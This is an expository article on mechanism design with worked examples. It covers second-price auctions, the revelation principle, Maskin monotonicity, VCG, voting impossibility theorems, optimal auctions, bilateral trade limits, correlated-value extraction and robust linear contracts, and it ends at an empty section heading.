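# Mechanism design when participants' values are unknown and they make mistakes

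## What does a mechanism assume about its participants?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that deals with choosing the rules of a game. Most of game theory predicts how people will play a given game, whereas a mechanism designer starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules that produce it. Economists have used it to write rules for selling radio spectrum, assigning pupils to schools and placing medical graduates in hospitals. In each case the participants know something the designer does not, usually how much they value the options, and they have no reason to reveal it unless the rules give them one.

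The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences wrote the survey *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) for the Nobel memorial prize that Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson shared that year. It traces the field to a 1960 paper by Hurwicz. The early work compared institutions by how much communication and computation they need. Hurwicz introduced incentives in a 1972 paper, and most applications came later.

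A mechanism's outcome depends on what the participants want, what they know about one another and how well they play. A designer has to assume something about all three before proving anything, and people often don't play as assumed.

### The parts of a design

A *mechanism* is a set of rules that fixes what each participant may do and which outcome follows from their combined actions. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) quotes Hurwicz, who pictured each participant at a console with dials, with the settings of all the dials together determining who gets what. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) gives the usual formal definition, in which a mechanism consists of a set of messages open to each participant and an outcome function that assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. The planner publishes the rules and commits to them before anyone acts.

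The sealed-bid second-price auction is a simple example. One object is for sale. Each bidder writes down an amount without seeing the other bids, the highest bidder wins, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Sellers of postage stamps used this format as early as 1893, and William Vickrey worked out its theory in 1961. Suppose one bidder values the object at $40, meaning she would be equally happy to have the object or $40.

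Her *type* is everything she privately knows that matters to the design. Here that is mainly her $40 value for the object, though it can also include what she has heard about her rivals. The designer's goal is a *social choice function*, which gives the desired outcome for each combination of types. For example, the function "give the object to whoever values it most" gives it to the $40 bidder when the types are $40, $30 and $25. A mechanism *implements* the function if the behaviour it induces leads to the desired outcomes.

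To predict how participants will behave in a mechanism, the designer needs a *solution concept*, which is an assumption about how they play. One of the two standard solution concepts assumes that each participant plays a *dominant* strategy, which is their best choice whatever the others do. The other, *Nash equilibrium*, assumes that each participant's strategy is a best reply to the strategies the others are using.

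### Why a bid of $50 never helps

The $40 bidder might be tempted to bid $50 to improve her chances. Only her rivals' highest bid matters to her, and there are three cases.

| Highest rival bid | If she bids $40 | If she bids $50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $30 | wins, pays $30, gains $10 | wins, pays $30, gains $10 |
| $45 | does not win, gains nothing | wins, pays $45, is $5 worse off |
| $55 | does not win, gains nothing | does not win, gains nothing |

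Bidding $50 instead of $40 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between the two, and then she pays more than the object is worth to her. Bidding too little can also leave her worse off. If she bids $30 and the highest rival bid is $35, she loses an object she could have won at a gain of $5. If her $30 bid wins, she pays the same price she would have paid had she bid $40.

Brown University's course notes *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025) give the proof in general form. Let *v* be the bidder's value and *p* the highest rival bid. She cannot change *p*, only whether she wins at that price, and winning is worth *v* − *p* to her. She wants to win if *p* is below *v* and lose if *p* is above it, and a bid of *v* has exactly that effect. So bidding *v* always gets her the best available result, and she does not need to know *p*.

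Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, assumed for this argument that the bidders do not collude. To prevent the seller from slipping in a fake late bid just under the top one, he proposed that a trustworthy third party collect all the bids first. The argument also requires that the winner pay exactly the second-highest bid. Vickrey showed that if the winner paid the third-highest bid instead, bidders should bid somewhat above their values, because a bidder could then sometimes beat a rival whose bid exceeds that bidder's value and still pay less than that value.

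### Three strengths of incentive compatibility

A mechanism is *incentive-compatible* when truthful reporting is each participant's best choice under the stated solution concept. The second-price auction meets the most demanding version. A first-price auction, in which the winner pays her own bid, meets no version, because a bidder who bids her full value can never gain.

How far below her value she should bid depends on the competition. If there are *N* bidders and each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100, then in Vickrey's equilibrium everyone bids (*N* − 1)/*N* of their value. Against one rival, the $40 bidder should bid $20. The rival also bids half his value, so his bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $50. A bid of *b* therefore wins with probability *b*/50 and gains her 40 − *b* if it wins, so her expected gain is largest at *b* = 20. Against four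 rivals she should bid $32. To bid well, she has to know how many rivals there are, how their values are distributed and that they are playing the equilibrium too.

Brooks and Du (2021), in *Tutorial on Robust Auction Design*, define three grades of incentive compatibility for *direct* mechanisms, in which participants simply report their types. Here *t* is everyone's true types, *tᵢ* is participant *i*'s type, and *t₋ᵢ* is the others' types. Their reports, which may be false, are *rᵢ* and *r₋ᵢ*. The outcome that the rules assign to a set of reports is *f*, and participant *i*'s payoff is *uᵢ*.

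| Grade | Truth is the best report ... | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dominant-strategy (*strategy-proof*) | whatever the others report | *uᵢ*(*f*(*tᵢ*, *r₋ᵢ*), *t*) ≥ *uᵢ*(*f*(*rᵢ*, *r₋ᵢ*), *t*) for all *t*, *rᵢ*, *r₋ᵢ* |
| Ex post | whatever the others' types are, if they report them truthfully | *uᵢ*(*f*(*tᵢ*, *t₋ᵢ*), *t*) ≥ *uᵢ*(*f*(*rᵢ*, *t₋ᵢ*), *t*) for all *t*, *rᵢ* |
| Bayesian | on average over the others' types, if they report truthfully | the ex post inequality, but only in expectation over *t₋ᵢ*, given what *i* believes |

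The first two grades coincide when each participant's payoff depends only on the outcome and her own type. This condition holds for someone buying a painting to hang in her own home. It fails for wholesalers bidding for goods that they will all resell in the same town, because each one's estimate of the resale price is useful information to the others. A rival's false report can then distort the price or the allocation so that honesty becomes a poor reply, even though it is the best reply to an honest rival. *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms* (2026) rightly calls the own-type condition a substantive assumption.

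### The revelation principle

A designer could in principle use any game, such as rising prices, sealed bids, or rounds of haggling. The search for a mechanism is manageable because of the *revelation principle*, the result that anything a mechanism achieves in equilibrium can also be achieved by one in which participants report their types and reporting them truthfully is optimal.

The proof starts with any mechanism and an equilibrium of it, in which participant *i* sends the message *sᵢ*(*tᵢ*) when her type is *tᵢ*. It then constructs a direct mechanism, in which participants report their types and the outcome is whatever the original rules would give if each report *rᵢ* were replaced by the message *sᵢ*(*rᵢ*). If a participant of type *tᵢ* could gain by reporting *rᵢ* instead, she could also have gained in the original mechanism by sending *sᵢ*(*rᵢ*) instead of *sᵢ*(*tᵢ*), which contradicts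 the assumption that the original strategies were an equilibrium. So truthful reporting is an equilibrium of the direct mechanism, and it gives the original outcome.

In the direct version of the two-bidder first-price auction, the bidders report their values and the auctioneer enters half of each report as the bid. The $40 bidder reports $40 and the auctioneer enters $20. She has no reason to shade her report because the auctioneer already halves it. This mechanism is truthful only in the Bayesian sense. Halving is the right adjustment for two bidders with evenly spread values, so the designer must now know the distribution of values, which the bidders had to know in the original auction.

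The revelation principle is most useful for showing that a goal cannot be reached. If no truthful direct mechanism reaches it, no mechanism reaches it in equilibrium. The principle has several gaps as a guide to what to build. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that the truthful version is not guaranteed to be simple, fast or even computable.

Another gap is that truth-telling may be only one of several equilibria, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences considers the principle's main omission. Even the second-price auction has bad Nash equilibria. Suppose one bidder values the object at $40 but bids zero, while a rival values it at $30 but bids $100. The rival wins and pays nothing, and the first bidder could win only by paying $100. Neither gains by changing their bid, so the object goes to the bidder who values it less. A designer who wants every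 equilibrium to give the right outcome needs *full* implementation, which is harder to achieve.

The proof also assumes that participants play an equilibrium of the original game. Hammond (1989), in *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies*, reworked it for participants whose reasoning is sensible but need not end in equilibrium, and found that the outcome then depends on more than their types unless they all have dominant strategies. If participants act as well as report, the direct mechanism must also recommend actions, and it must be optimal for participants to report honestly and follow the recommendations. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) proves such a version for a human designer and AI agents that learn more after they have reported.

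### Values, beliefs and play

Every design relies on assumptions about what participants value, what they believe and how they play. A designer can weaken any one of these assumptions without changing the other two.

*Values* may be known to everyone, including the designer, who then has nothing to elicit. They may be known to all the participants but not to the designer, as when two neighbours both know what a shared fence is worth to each of them but the judge does not. Maskin's work on full implementation began with this case. Or each participant may know only her own value, as in a sealed-bid auction among strangers.

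*Beliefs* are what each participant thinks about the others' values, about the others' beliefs, and so on. According to Brooks and Du, the rules, the strategies in use, and a single prior distribution from which all beliefs derive are *common knowledge* in the standard models. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Robert Wilson objected in 1987 that the rules of an auction may well be common knowledge, but one bidder's probability estimates about another are not. Bergemann and Morris (2012), in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, addressed his objection by enlarging the set of types. The $40 bidder becomes many types, such as one who thinks her rivals are rich, one who thinks they are poor, and one who suspects they have heard about her. These types may all bid differently in a first-price auction, but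 they all bid $40 in a second-price auction.

The designer's beliefs also matter, even when the rules are strategy-proof. *Stable Mechanisms* (2026) notes that dominant strategies free participants from guessing about one another, but uncertainty about the distribution of types remains critical for the designer. For example, if a seller wants revenue, has no use for the object and believes that values are evenly spread from $0 to $100, the best minimum price is $50, however many bidders there are. A bidder who values the object at $40 then doesn't get it, even if nobody else wants it. If values are in fact evenly spread from $0 to only $60, the best minimum is $30, and the seller loses sales by setting it at $50, even though everyone bids truthfully.

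*Play* is the assumption about how well participants choose. Designers usually assume that participants choose optimally. They may instead assume predictable mistakes, such as thinking only a step or two ahead about what rivals will do. The most cautious designers assume nothing about how some participants will choose, because those participants may be malfunctioning, malicious or following a logic that nobody has modelled.

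A solution concept is itself an assumption about mistakes. Nash equilibrium requires that nobody chooses badly and that everybody correctly anticipates everybody else's strategy. Dominant strategies require much less, because a participant only has to find her own best report and may believe anything about the others. In a strategy-proof mechanism, other people's mistakes don't change her best report, but they can still lead to a bad outcome. Suppose a careless rival bids $60 for an object worth $35 to him. The $40 bidder's best bid is still $40, but the rival wins and pays $40, even though he values the object less than she does.

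Vickrey also argued that where "errors in evaluation, or mistakes in strategy" spoil a first-price sale, switching to the second-price rule would raise the total gain to buyers and seller. This holds if bidders who miscalculate under the first-price rule see that they should bid their value under the second-price rule. Li reports that laboratory bidders often do not see this.

### Kinds of mistake

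A *mistake* is a choice that is worse than another available choice by the participant's own values, given what the participant knows. A bidder in a first-price auction who sensibly offers $20 and loses to a bid of $25 may regret her offer, but she had bad luck and did not make a mistake.

Some participants understand the situation and still choose badly. The bidder who values the item at $40 knows that the winner pays the second-highest bid, but she thinks "a higher bid wins more often" and bids $50. She hasn't worked through the cases in the table above. Doing so requires what Li calls thinking contingently about other people's unobserved moves. Some rules, which he calls obviously strategy-proof, make this unnecessary.

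Sound reasoning from a false belief can produce a bad bid. If the bidder thinks she will have to pay her own bid, offering $20 is sensible, but under the real rules, with a best rival bid of $30, she loses the auction and misses a gain of $10. This is a mistake in the strict sense only if she had the information to know better. Sometimes the organiser causes the error. The US clearinghouse that matches new doctors to hospitals once told applicants that ranking jobs honestly was in their interest, though its algorithm at the time did not guarantee this. Google made a similar false claim about its early advertising auctions. Li believes that both were honest errors. Participants who believed these claims reported truthfully when a strategic report might have served them better.

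Participants can also be wrong about each other, and how much this matters depends on the auction format. A bidder in a second-price auction loses nothing by being entirely wrong about her rivals. In the first-price auction with four rivals, a bidder who thinks she has only one rival bids $20 instead of $32. Her chance of winning falls from about 2.6% to 0.4%, and her expected gain drops by more than half.

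Bidders also make random slips, such as typing $400 instead of $40. A slip isn't evidence of what the bidder believes or how she reasons, and she would correct it if she noticed. A confirmation screen catches many slips but doesn't help a bidder whose mistaken bid of $50 was deliberate. A clearer explanation of the payment rule helps a bidder who misread it, but perhaps not one who understood it and drew the wrong conclusion.

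A designer who sees only the bids has trouble telling these apart. A bid of $50 may not even be a mistake, since a careful bidder would also bid $50 if the object were worth $50 to her.

### Paying for a stated probability

Sometimes the designer wants to learn a belief and not a value, such as how likely a bridge is to need repair within the year. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment for a stated probability that is highest in expectation when the statement matches the belief. The quadratic score is the simplest for a single yes-or-no event. If the participant states the probability *r*, she receives

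1 − (*x* − *r*)²

where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose that her real belief is *p*. Her expected payment is 1 − *p*(1 − *r*)² − (1 − *p*)*r*², which rearranges to

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on what she says, and it is smallest when *r* = *p*.

Not every plausible payment rule makes honest reporting the best choice. Suppose the designer paid *r* dollars if the event happened and 1 − *r* dollars if it did not, where *r* is the reported probability. Someone who believes the event is 70% likely would expect 58 cents from reporting 70% and 70 cents from reporting 100%, so she would report 100%. Under the quadratic score, she would expect 79 cents from reporting 70% and 70 cents from reporting 100%.

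The result assumes that she cares only about the expected payment, so she must not mind risk or have any stake in the event or in what others do with her answer. The incentive is also weak close to the truth, because the expected loss grows with the square of the misstatement. If she believes 70% but says 80%, she loses one cent on average, so a small outside reason to misreport, or a mild dislike of thinking hard about the number, is enough to outweigh the score.

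## What can rules achieve when only values are unknown?

If participants never make mistakes, the designer's only difficulty is that she does not know their values. How much she can achieve depends on whether participants know one another's values, and on what she knows about the distribution of values and about participants' beliefs. Rules that rely on such knowledge achieve more when it is correct, but some fail badly when it is slightly wrong.

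### When participants know one another's values

In *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) gives the example of an energy authority that must pick one fuel for two consumers. Alice cares mostly about convenience and Bob about safety. How they rank the fuels depends on whether they put more weight on the present (state 1) or the future (state 2). Both consumers know the state, but the authority does not.

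| | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | gas | nuclear | nuclear | oil |
| Second | oil | oil | gas | gas |
| Third | coal | coal | coal | coal |
| Worst | nuclear | gas | oil | nuclear |

The authority wants a fuel that both consumers rank first or second, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. It could ask them which state it is and toss a coin between oil and gas if they disagree. But Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always answers "state 2", and Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he always answers "state 1". The authority therefore tosses a coin every time and picks the right fuel half the time.

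It does better by letting Alice choose a row and Bob a column of this grid:

| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice: top | oil | coal |
| Alice: bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob prefers left whatever Alice does, because he ranks oil above coal and nuclear above gas. Alice expects this and chooses top, because she prefers oil to nuclear. In state 2, Alice prefers bottom whatever Bob does, and Bob then chooses right to get gas instead of nuclear. Each state has a single Nash equilibrium, and it gives the right fuel, so this is full implementation. Neither equilibrium produces coal or nuclear power, which are in the grid only to make the wrong choices unattractive.

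This works because the authority's goal is *monotonic*. A social choice function is monotonic if, whenever it gives outcome *a* in one state, it also gives *a* in every other state where *a* has not fallen relative to any alternative in anyone's ranking. Oil falls below coal and nuclear in Alice's ranking between states 1 and 2, so monotonicity allows the authority to switch from oil to gas.

Maskin then changes the example so that the goal is no longer monotonic. State 1 stays the same. State 2 now differs from it only in that Alice ranks nuclear above coal and the authority wants nuclear power instead of oil. No mechanism can achieve this goal. It would need an equilibrium that gives oil in state 1, but the same strategies would also be an equilibrium in state 2 and would still give oil. Bob's ranking is the same in both states, so he still has no reason to deviate. Alice would deviate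 only to get gas, the one fuel she prefers to oil. But she also prefers gas to oil in state 1, so if she could get it by deviating, the strategies would not have been an equilibrium there.

By the same argument, every social choice function that a designer can fully implement in Nash equilibrium must be monotonic. Maskin proved in 1977 (published in 1999 as *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*) that monotonicity is also sufficient if there are at least three participants and the function satisfies *no veto power*, which means it must choose an outcome if everyone except possibly one person ranks that outcome first. This condition holds automatically when three or more people divide goods among themselves, because each wants the largest share and so no two agree on the best division.

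The designer has to punish anyone who departs from the equilibrium, and a third participant helps identify who did. If only Alice and Bob take part and their messages conflict, the designer may be unable to tell which of them deviated. With three people, if two messages match, the designer can tell that the third person deviated. Two people are sometimes enough, as in the energy grid example. Moore and Repullo (1988) showed that rules played in stages can implement even non-monotonic goals if everyone plays exactly as predicted.

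### Private values and money

Strangers don't know one another's values, so the designer needs a rule that makes honesty worthwhile for each person separately, and she can use money to do this. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends Vickrey's second-price auction to any choice among options. Edward Clarke published a version in 1971, and Theodore Groves published another in 1973. Each participant reports a value for every option, and the designer picks the option with the highest total reported value. Each participant pays the amount by which her presence lowers the total value the others get, according to their reports.

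For example, three neighbours are choosing between a playground and a car park.

| | Value of playground | Value of car park | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | $60 | $0 | $0 |
| Ben | $0 | $50 | $20 |
| Cara | $0 | $40 | $10 |

The car park wins by $90 to $60. Without Ben, the playground would have won by $60 to $40. His presence leaves the other two with $40 of value instead of $60, so he pays $20. Without Cara, the playground would have won by $60 to $50, so she pays $10. Ann doesn't change the result and pays nothing.

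Ben's gain is his own value for the chosen option, plus the others' reported values for it, minus the total that the others would have had without him. His report doesn't affect the last amount, so he wants the designer to maximise the sum of his true value and the others' reported values. She does that if he reports honestly, so honesty is his best choice. In an auction of one object, the runner-up would have received the object if the winner had been absent, so the winner pays the runner-up's bid.

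The argument requires private values, which Chung and Ely (2019), in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions*, describe as the case where participants have all the information relevant to their own preferences. It also requires the $30 to leave the neighbourhood. If the neighbours shared it equally, Ann would gain by claiming that the playground is worth $80 to her. The car park would still win, but Ben would pay $40 and Cara $30, and Ann's share would rise from $10 to about $23. The rule is also vulnerable to collusion. If Ben and Cara both claim $100, the car park would win even with one of them absent, so neither pays anything. They could do this even if the car park were worth only $5 to each of them.

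### Voting without money

Many decisions must be made without payments. Allan Gibbard (in 1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (in 1975) independently proved that this severely limits what a designer can do. Suppose there are at least three options, voters may rank them in any order, and the rule picks one winner without using chance and allows each option to win for some set of ballots. Such a rule is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins.

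Under plurality voting, a voter can gain by misreporting her preferences. Suppose three voters support A, three support B, and a seventh prefers C, then B, then A. Ties between A and B go to A. If the seventh voter votes honestly for C, A wins, but she can make B win by voting for B, and she prefers B to A.

Every strategy-proof rule of the kind the theorem covers is also monotonic, which is Maskin's condition. Suppose that a voter's ranking changes but the winner *a* does not fall relative to any other option, and that reporting the new ranking makes *b* win instead. If she now prefers *a* to *b*, she gains by reporting her old ranking. If she now prefers *b* to *a*, she must have preferred *b* before as well, and would have gained then by reporting the new ranking. Either way, the rule is not strategy-proof. Eitan Muller and Satterthwaite proved in 1977 that when every strict ranking of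 three or more options is possible, the only monotonic rules with a single winner are dictatorships, apart from rules under which some option can never win. Maskin's theorem therefore helps a designer only if she can exclude some rankings, as the energy authority can, or accepts any of several winners.

Strategy-proof voting is possible when one of the theorem's conditions fails. Majority voting between two options is strategy-proof. So is drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice, though this sometimes elects a candidate whom nearly everyone dislikes. A more useful strategy-proof rule is to choose the median of the voters' ideals, which works when the options lie on a line and each voter prefers options closer to her ideal. If five office workers want temperatures of 18, 19, 21, 22 and 24 degrees, the median is 21. The worker who wants 24 gains nothing by asking for 30,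 because the median stays at 21. Asking for less than 21 would lower the median, moving it further from the temperature she wants.

### When the designer knows the distribution

A seller usually wants revenue, which may require her to turn down some sales. In 1981, Roger Myerson worked out the revenue-maximising auction for a seller who knows the distribution of each bidder's value. Suppose there are two bidders, whose values are independent and uniform on [0, 1], and the seller has no use for the object.

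Consider first a single bidder who faces a price of *p*. She buys with probability 1 − *p*, so the seller expects *p*(1 − *p*). If the seller lowers the price a little to attract a buyer with value *v*, she gains a sale at *v* but earns less from every buyer with a higher value. The net effect per unit of extra sales is *v* − (1 − *v*), or 2*v* − 1. Myerson called this the bidder's *virtual value*. For a general distribution with density *f* and cumulative distribution *F*, it is

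*v* − (1 − *F*(*v*))/*f*(*v*).

He proved that in any Bayesian incentive-compatible auction that leaves the lowest type with no gain, the seller's expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of whoever gets the object. So she should give it to the bidder with the highest virtual value and keep it if every virtual value is negative. Applying this rule directly requires the virtual value to rise with the value, as it does here. Since 2*v* − 1 is negative below 1/2, the best auction in the example is a second-price auction with a reserve (minimum) price of 1/2.

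| Bidders' values | Probability | Average revenue, no reserve | Average revenue, reserve of 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both above 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| One above 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Both below 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Overall | | 1/3 | 5/12 |

The reserve earns the seller an extra 1/12 on average, but the bidders lose 1/6. They lose more than the seller gains because the object goes unsold a quarter of the time. If the bidders differ, the best auction may also favour the weaker one. Suppose the second bidder's value is uniform on [0, 2], so her virtual value is 2*v* − 2. A first bidder with a value of 0.9 then beats a second bidder with a value of 1.3, because their virtual values are 0.8 and 0.6. The seller handicaps the stronger bidder to push her to pay more.

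A first-price auction without a reserve also brings in 1/3 on average, since each bidder offers half of her value and the higher value averages 2/3. This is an instance of *revenue equivalence*, the result that any two auctions earn the same expected revenue if they allocate the object in the same way and leave the lowest types with no gain. But Bergemann and Morris report that if each bidder also gets a noisy signal of her rival's value, equivalence fails and neither auction format reliably earns more.

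The seller may gain more from finding another bidder than from studying the distribution of values. With three bidders and no reserve, she earns the second-highest value, which averages 1/2, compared with an average of 5/12 from two bidders and the ideal reserve. Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer proved a general version of this comparison in 1996 for bidders whose values are drawn independently from the same distribution, under a condition like the one on virtual values above.

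### Trade between two people

Suppose one person owns an object that another may want to buy, and their values for it are independent and uniformly distributed between $0 and $100. They should trade whenever the buyer's value is higher. Under VCG, the buyer pays the seller's value and the seller receives the buyer's value. If the seller's value is $40 and the buyer's is $60, the buyer pays $40, the seller receives $60, and someone else has to supply the missing $20.

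Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism can make trade happen exactly when it should, give both people a reason to take part, and need no outside money. This holds even if honesty only has to be optimal in the Bayesian sense. The proof assumes that the ranges of the two values overlap and that every value in each range is possible. In the example, VCG needs a subsidy equal to the whole gain from trade, about $16.67 on average. Any other mechanism that always produces the right trades and that both people are willing to join needs an average subsidy at least as large.

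Without a subsidy, some trades that would benefit both sides don't happen. Suppose the buyer and seller name prices at the same time, and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's asking price. In one equilibrium, a buyer with value *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 8.33 dollars and a seller with value *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 25 dollars. The $60 buyer offers $48.33 and the $40 seller asks for $51.67, so they don't trade. In this equilibrium, trade happens only if the buyer's value is at least $25 higher than the seller's. Buyers and sellers still get 84% of the possible gains on average, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no unsubsidised mechanism can do better in this case.

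The obstacle shrinks as more buyers and sellers join a market for private goods, but it grows with the size of the group when the goods are public. Initial ownership also matters. If the two people each own half of the object at the start, they can reach an efficient outcome without a subsidy, because neither knows in advance whether they will buy or sell.

### When beliefs reveal values

So far, bidders' values have been independent, but in practice they are often correlated. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in papers of 1985 and 1988 that a seller who knows exactly how the values are correlated can often take the entire gain from trade.

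For example, suppose that two bidders each value an object at either $40 or $25, with equal probability, and that their values match 80% of the time. In a second-price auction, a $40 bidder gains $15 when her rival's value is $25, which happens 20% of the time, so her expected gain is $3. A $25 bidder gains nothing.

As a condition of entry, the seller now requires each bidder to pay $4 if her rival reports $40, and gives her $1 if her rival reports $25. Her own report doesn't affect this side payment, so bidding honestly is still a dominant strategy once she has entered. A $40 bidder expects to pay 0.8 × $4 − 0.2 × $1 = $3, which equals her expected gain from the auction. A $25 bidder expects to pay 0.2 × $4 − 0.8 × $1 = $0. Neither expects to gain or lose by taking part. The seller collects $34 on average, which is the average of the higher of the two values, compared with $31 from the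 second-price auction alone.

The side payment is a bet on the rival's value. It costs a $40 bidder more than a $25 bidder only because they hold different beliefs about the rival. Crémer and McLean's condition for extracting everything is that no type's belief is a weighted average of the other types' beliefs. Nearly all correlated distributions over a few possible values satisfy it, which makes the result hard to dismiss as a curiosity. (Schemes that pay reviewers according to how their reports compare with other people's rely on similar correlations.)

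But the scheme works only if the bidders believe exactly what the seller thinks they believe. If a $40 bidder thinks her rival is 90% likely to have the same value, she expects to gain $1.50 in the auction and lose $3.50 on the side payment, so she stays away. If she thinks the probability is 70%, she expects to keep $2. The side payments also have to be much larger when the bidders' values are only weakly correlated. If the rival's value matches only 51% of the time, the seller has to charge a bidder about $187 when the rival reports $40 and pay her about $180 otherwise, for an object worth at most $40. Few bidders could afford that or would accept the risk.

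Zvika Neeman identified a deeper problem in 2004. As Bergemann and Morris explain his result, full extraction requires a one-to-one relation between a bidder's value and her beliefs about the others. Suppose some $25 bidders, like the $40 bidders, think their rival is 80% likely to have a value of $40, perhaps because they have heard rumours. Any side payment that costs a $40 bidder $3 on average then costs these $25 bidders the same, and they have no gain to pay it from. The seller must either exclude them or leave the $40 bidders with some of their gain.

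### Rules that work whatever people believe

Results like Crémer and McLean's suggest that something is wrong with the assumptions. Wilson objected to them in *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes* (1987), calling for "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge" that useful analysis requires. Economists call this the *Wilson doctrine*, and many read it as asking for rules that don't depend on details such as probability distributions.

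A designer who doesn't know what participants believe could ask them and adjust the outcome to their answers, so her ignorance doesn't obviously call for simpler rules. *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, a 2007 paper by Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely, made this point but also gave a justification for using strategy-proof rules. They considered a seller who knows the distribution of values but judges each auction by its worst expected revenue over all the beliefs that bidders might hold. Under a regularity condition on the distribution, no auction does better by this measure than the best strategy-proof one.

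In *Robust mechanism design*, Bergemann and Morris (2005) studied a related problem, in which a designer wants a fixed social choice function to work whatever the participants believe about one another. Ex post incentive compatibility is sufficient, because if honesty is best for every combination of the others' types, it is also best on average under any belief. The condition is also necessary for a social choice function, because the function must work even for a participant who is certain that the others have a particular combination of types. For her, the Bayesian condition is the ex post condition for that combination. Since she could be certain of any combination, the function must meet every ex post condition. With private values, this means that the function must be strategy-proof.

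Asking about beliefs therefore doesn't help the designer when she wants one particular outcome for each combination of types, or when she cares only about the decision and can set payments freely. But if several outcomes are acceptable, choosing among them according to the participants' beliefs may let her achieve a goal that no ex post incentive-compatible rule achieves. Bergemann and Morris found that this can also happen when payments have to balance, because the designer can vary how the participants split them.

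### When the possible actions are unknown

An employer may know that a worker wants money for little effort without knowing everything the worker can do. Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015) studies an employer (the *principal*) who sees a worker's (the *agent's*) output but not his actions. She knows some of the actions he can take, but he may have others she has never thought of. She assigns no probabilities to these and judges each contract by its worst possible result. Both value money by its expected amount, and she can never pay him less than zero.

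Suppose she knows of one action that always produces $1,800 and costs the agent $200 in effort. She offers him a third of the output. The known action would give him $600 − $200 = $400, so he will choose another action only if it also gives him at least $400 after effort. His pay must then be at least $400 on average. She keeps twice what he gets, so she is sure of at least $800 on average, whatever other actions he has.

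A flat bonus of $600 for any output of at least $900 would give the agent the same $400 from the known action as the one-third share does. But if he can also produce exactly $900 with no effort, he will do so and collect $600, leaving the principal with $300. Under the one-third share, he would get only $300 for producing $900, so he would stay with the known action.

If the principal pays the agent a share *α* of output, her guarantee is the agent's net gain from the known action multiplied by (1 − *α*)/*α*. A larger share increases the agent's gain but leaves the principal less for each dollar of that gain. If the known action has expected output *E* and costs *c*, with *E* greater than *c*, the best share is √(*c*/*E*) and the guarantee is (√*E* − √*c*)². With *E* = $1,800 and *c* = $200, the best share is one third, which guarantees $800. A quarter would guarantee $750 and a half would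 guarantee $700. If the principal knows of several actions, she bases the share on the one that gives the highest guarantee.

Carroll's main theorem is that no contract guarantees the principal more than the best linear one does. To prove it, he draws any contract as a curve of pay against output. An action with random results is represented by an average of points on the curve. Carroll finds the average that leaves the principal worst off among those that pay the agent at least what he could get from a known action. This point lies on the edge of the region of possible averages, so a straight line can touch the region there and lie on or above the whole curve. Used as a contract, the line never pays the agent less than the original does, and it guarantees the principal at least as much. If the line includes a fixed payment, the principal can drop it and keep the money, because it doesn't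 affect the agent's choice.

The result stays the same even if the principal fears only one unknown action, as long as that action could be anything. Offering a menu of contracts, so that agents with different abilities choose different ones, doesn't raise the guarantee. The result does depend on the lower limit on pay. Without that limit, the principal could sell the agent the right to all the output for $1,600 and face no risk. Carroll notes that the model does not suit cases where the agent might get large private benefits from bad actions, such as stealing all the output.

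A single linear contract is best only if the principal doesn't randomise. Kambhampati's *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (2022) shows that choosing at random between linear contracts gives her a strictly higher guarantee whenever the best single linear contract has a positive share. This assumes she regards a lottery over contracts as protection against the worst case. The theorem supports the idea of tying the agent's pay to the principal's income better than it supports any particular percentage.

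### What robustness costs

In each of these settings, a designer who stops relying on some piece of knowledge gives up some of what she could have gained if it was correct. In the trading example, the buyer and seller could use a fixed price of $50 and trade only if both agree. Neither then needs to think about the other's strategy, but they miss every good trade in which both values are on the same side of $50. They get 75% of the possible gains instead of 84%. In Carroll's setting, a principal who was sure the agent's only alternative was to do nothing could pay him just enough to cover his $200 of effort and keep $1,600. The one-third share leaves her with $1,200 if he takes the known action.

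| What the designer stops relying on | Result if she relies on it and is right | Result without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The distribution of two bidders' values | 5/12, with the ideal reserve | 1/3, with no reserve |
| Bidders' beliefs about each other | $34, with side payments | $31, in a plain second-price auction |
| Traders' beliefs about each other | 84% of the possible gains | 75%, with a fixed price of $50 |
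| A complete list of the agent's actions | $1,600 | $1,200 from the known action, and at least $800 from any other |

These losses are modest compared with what can happen when the knowledge is wrong. If the principal pays the agent just enough to cover his effort, he gains nothing from the action she knows about. He will then abandon it for any action that takes no effort and earns him a few dollars, and she may end up with almost nothing.

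Sometimes, though, robustness prevents the designer from basing the choice on what participants report. If values are not private, robustness to beliefs requires ex post incentive compatibility. In 2006, Philippe Jehiel and colleagues studied this requirement when participants each hold several separate pieces of information that matter to the others as well as to themselves. They proved that, outside of special cases, the only non-random rules that meet it choose the same option whatever anyone reports, even with unlimited payments.

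## How often do people err when honesty is their best strategy?

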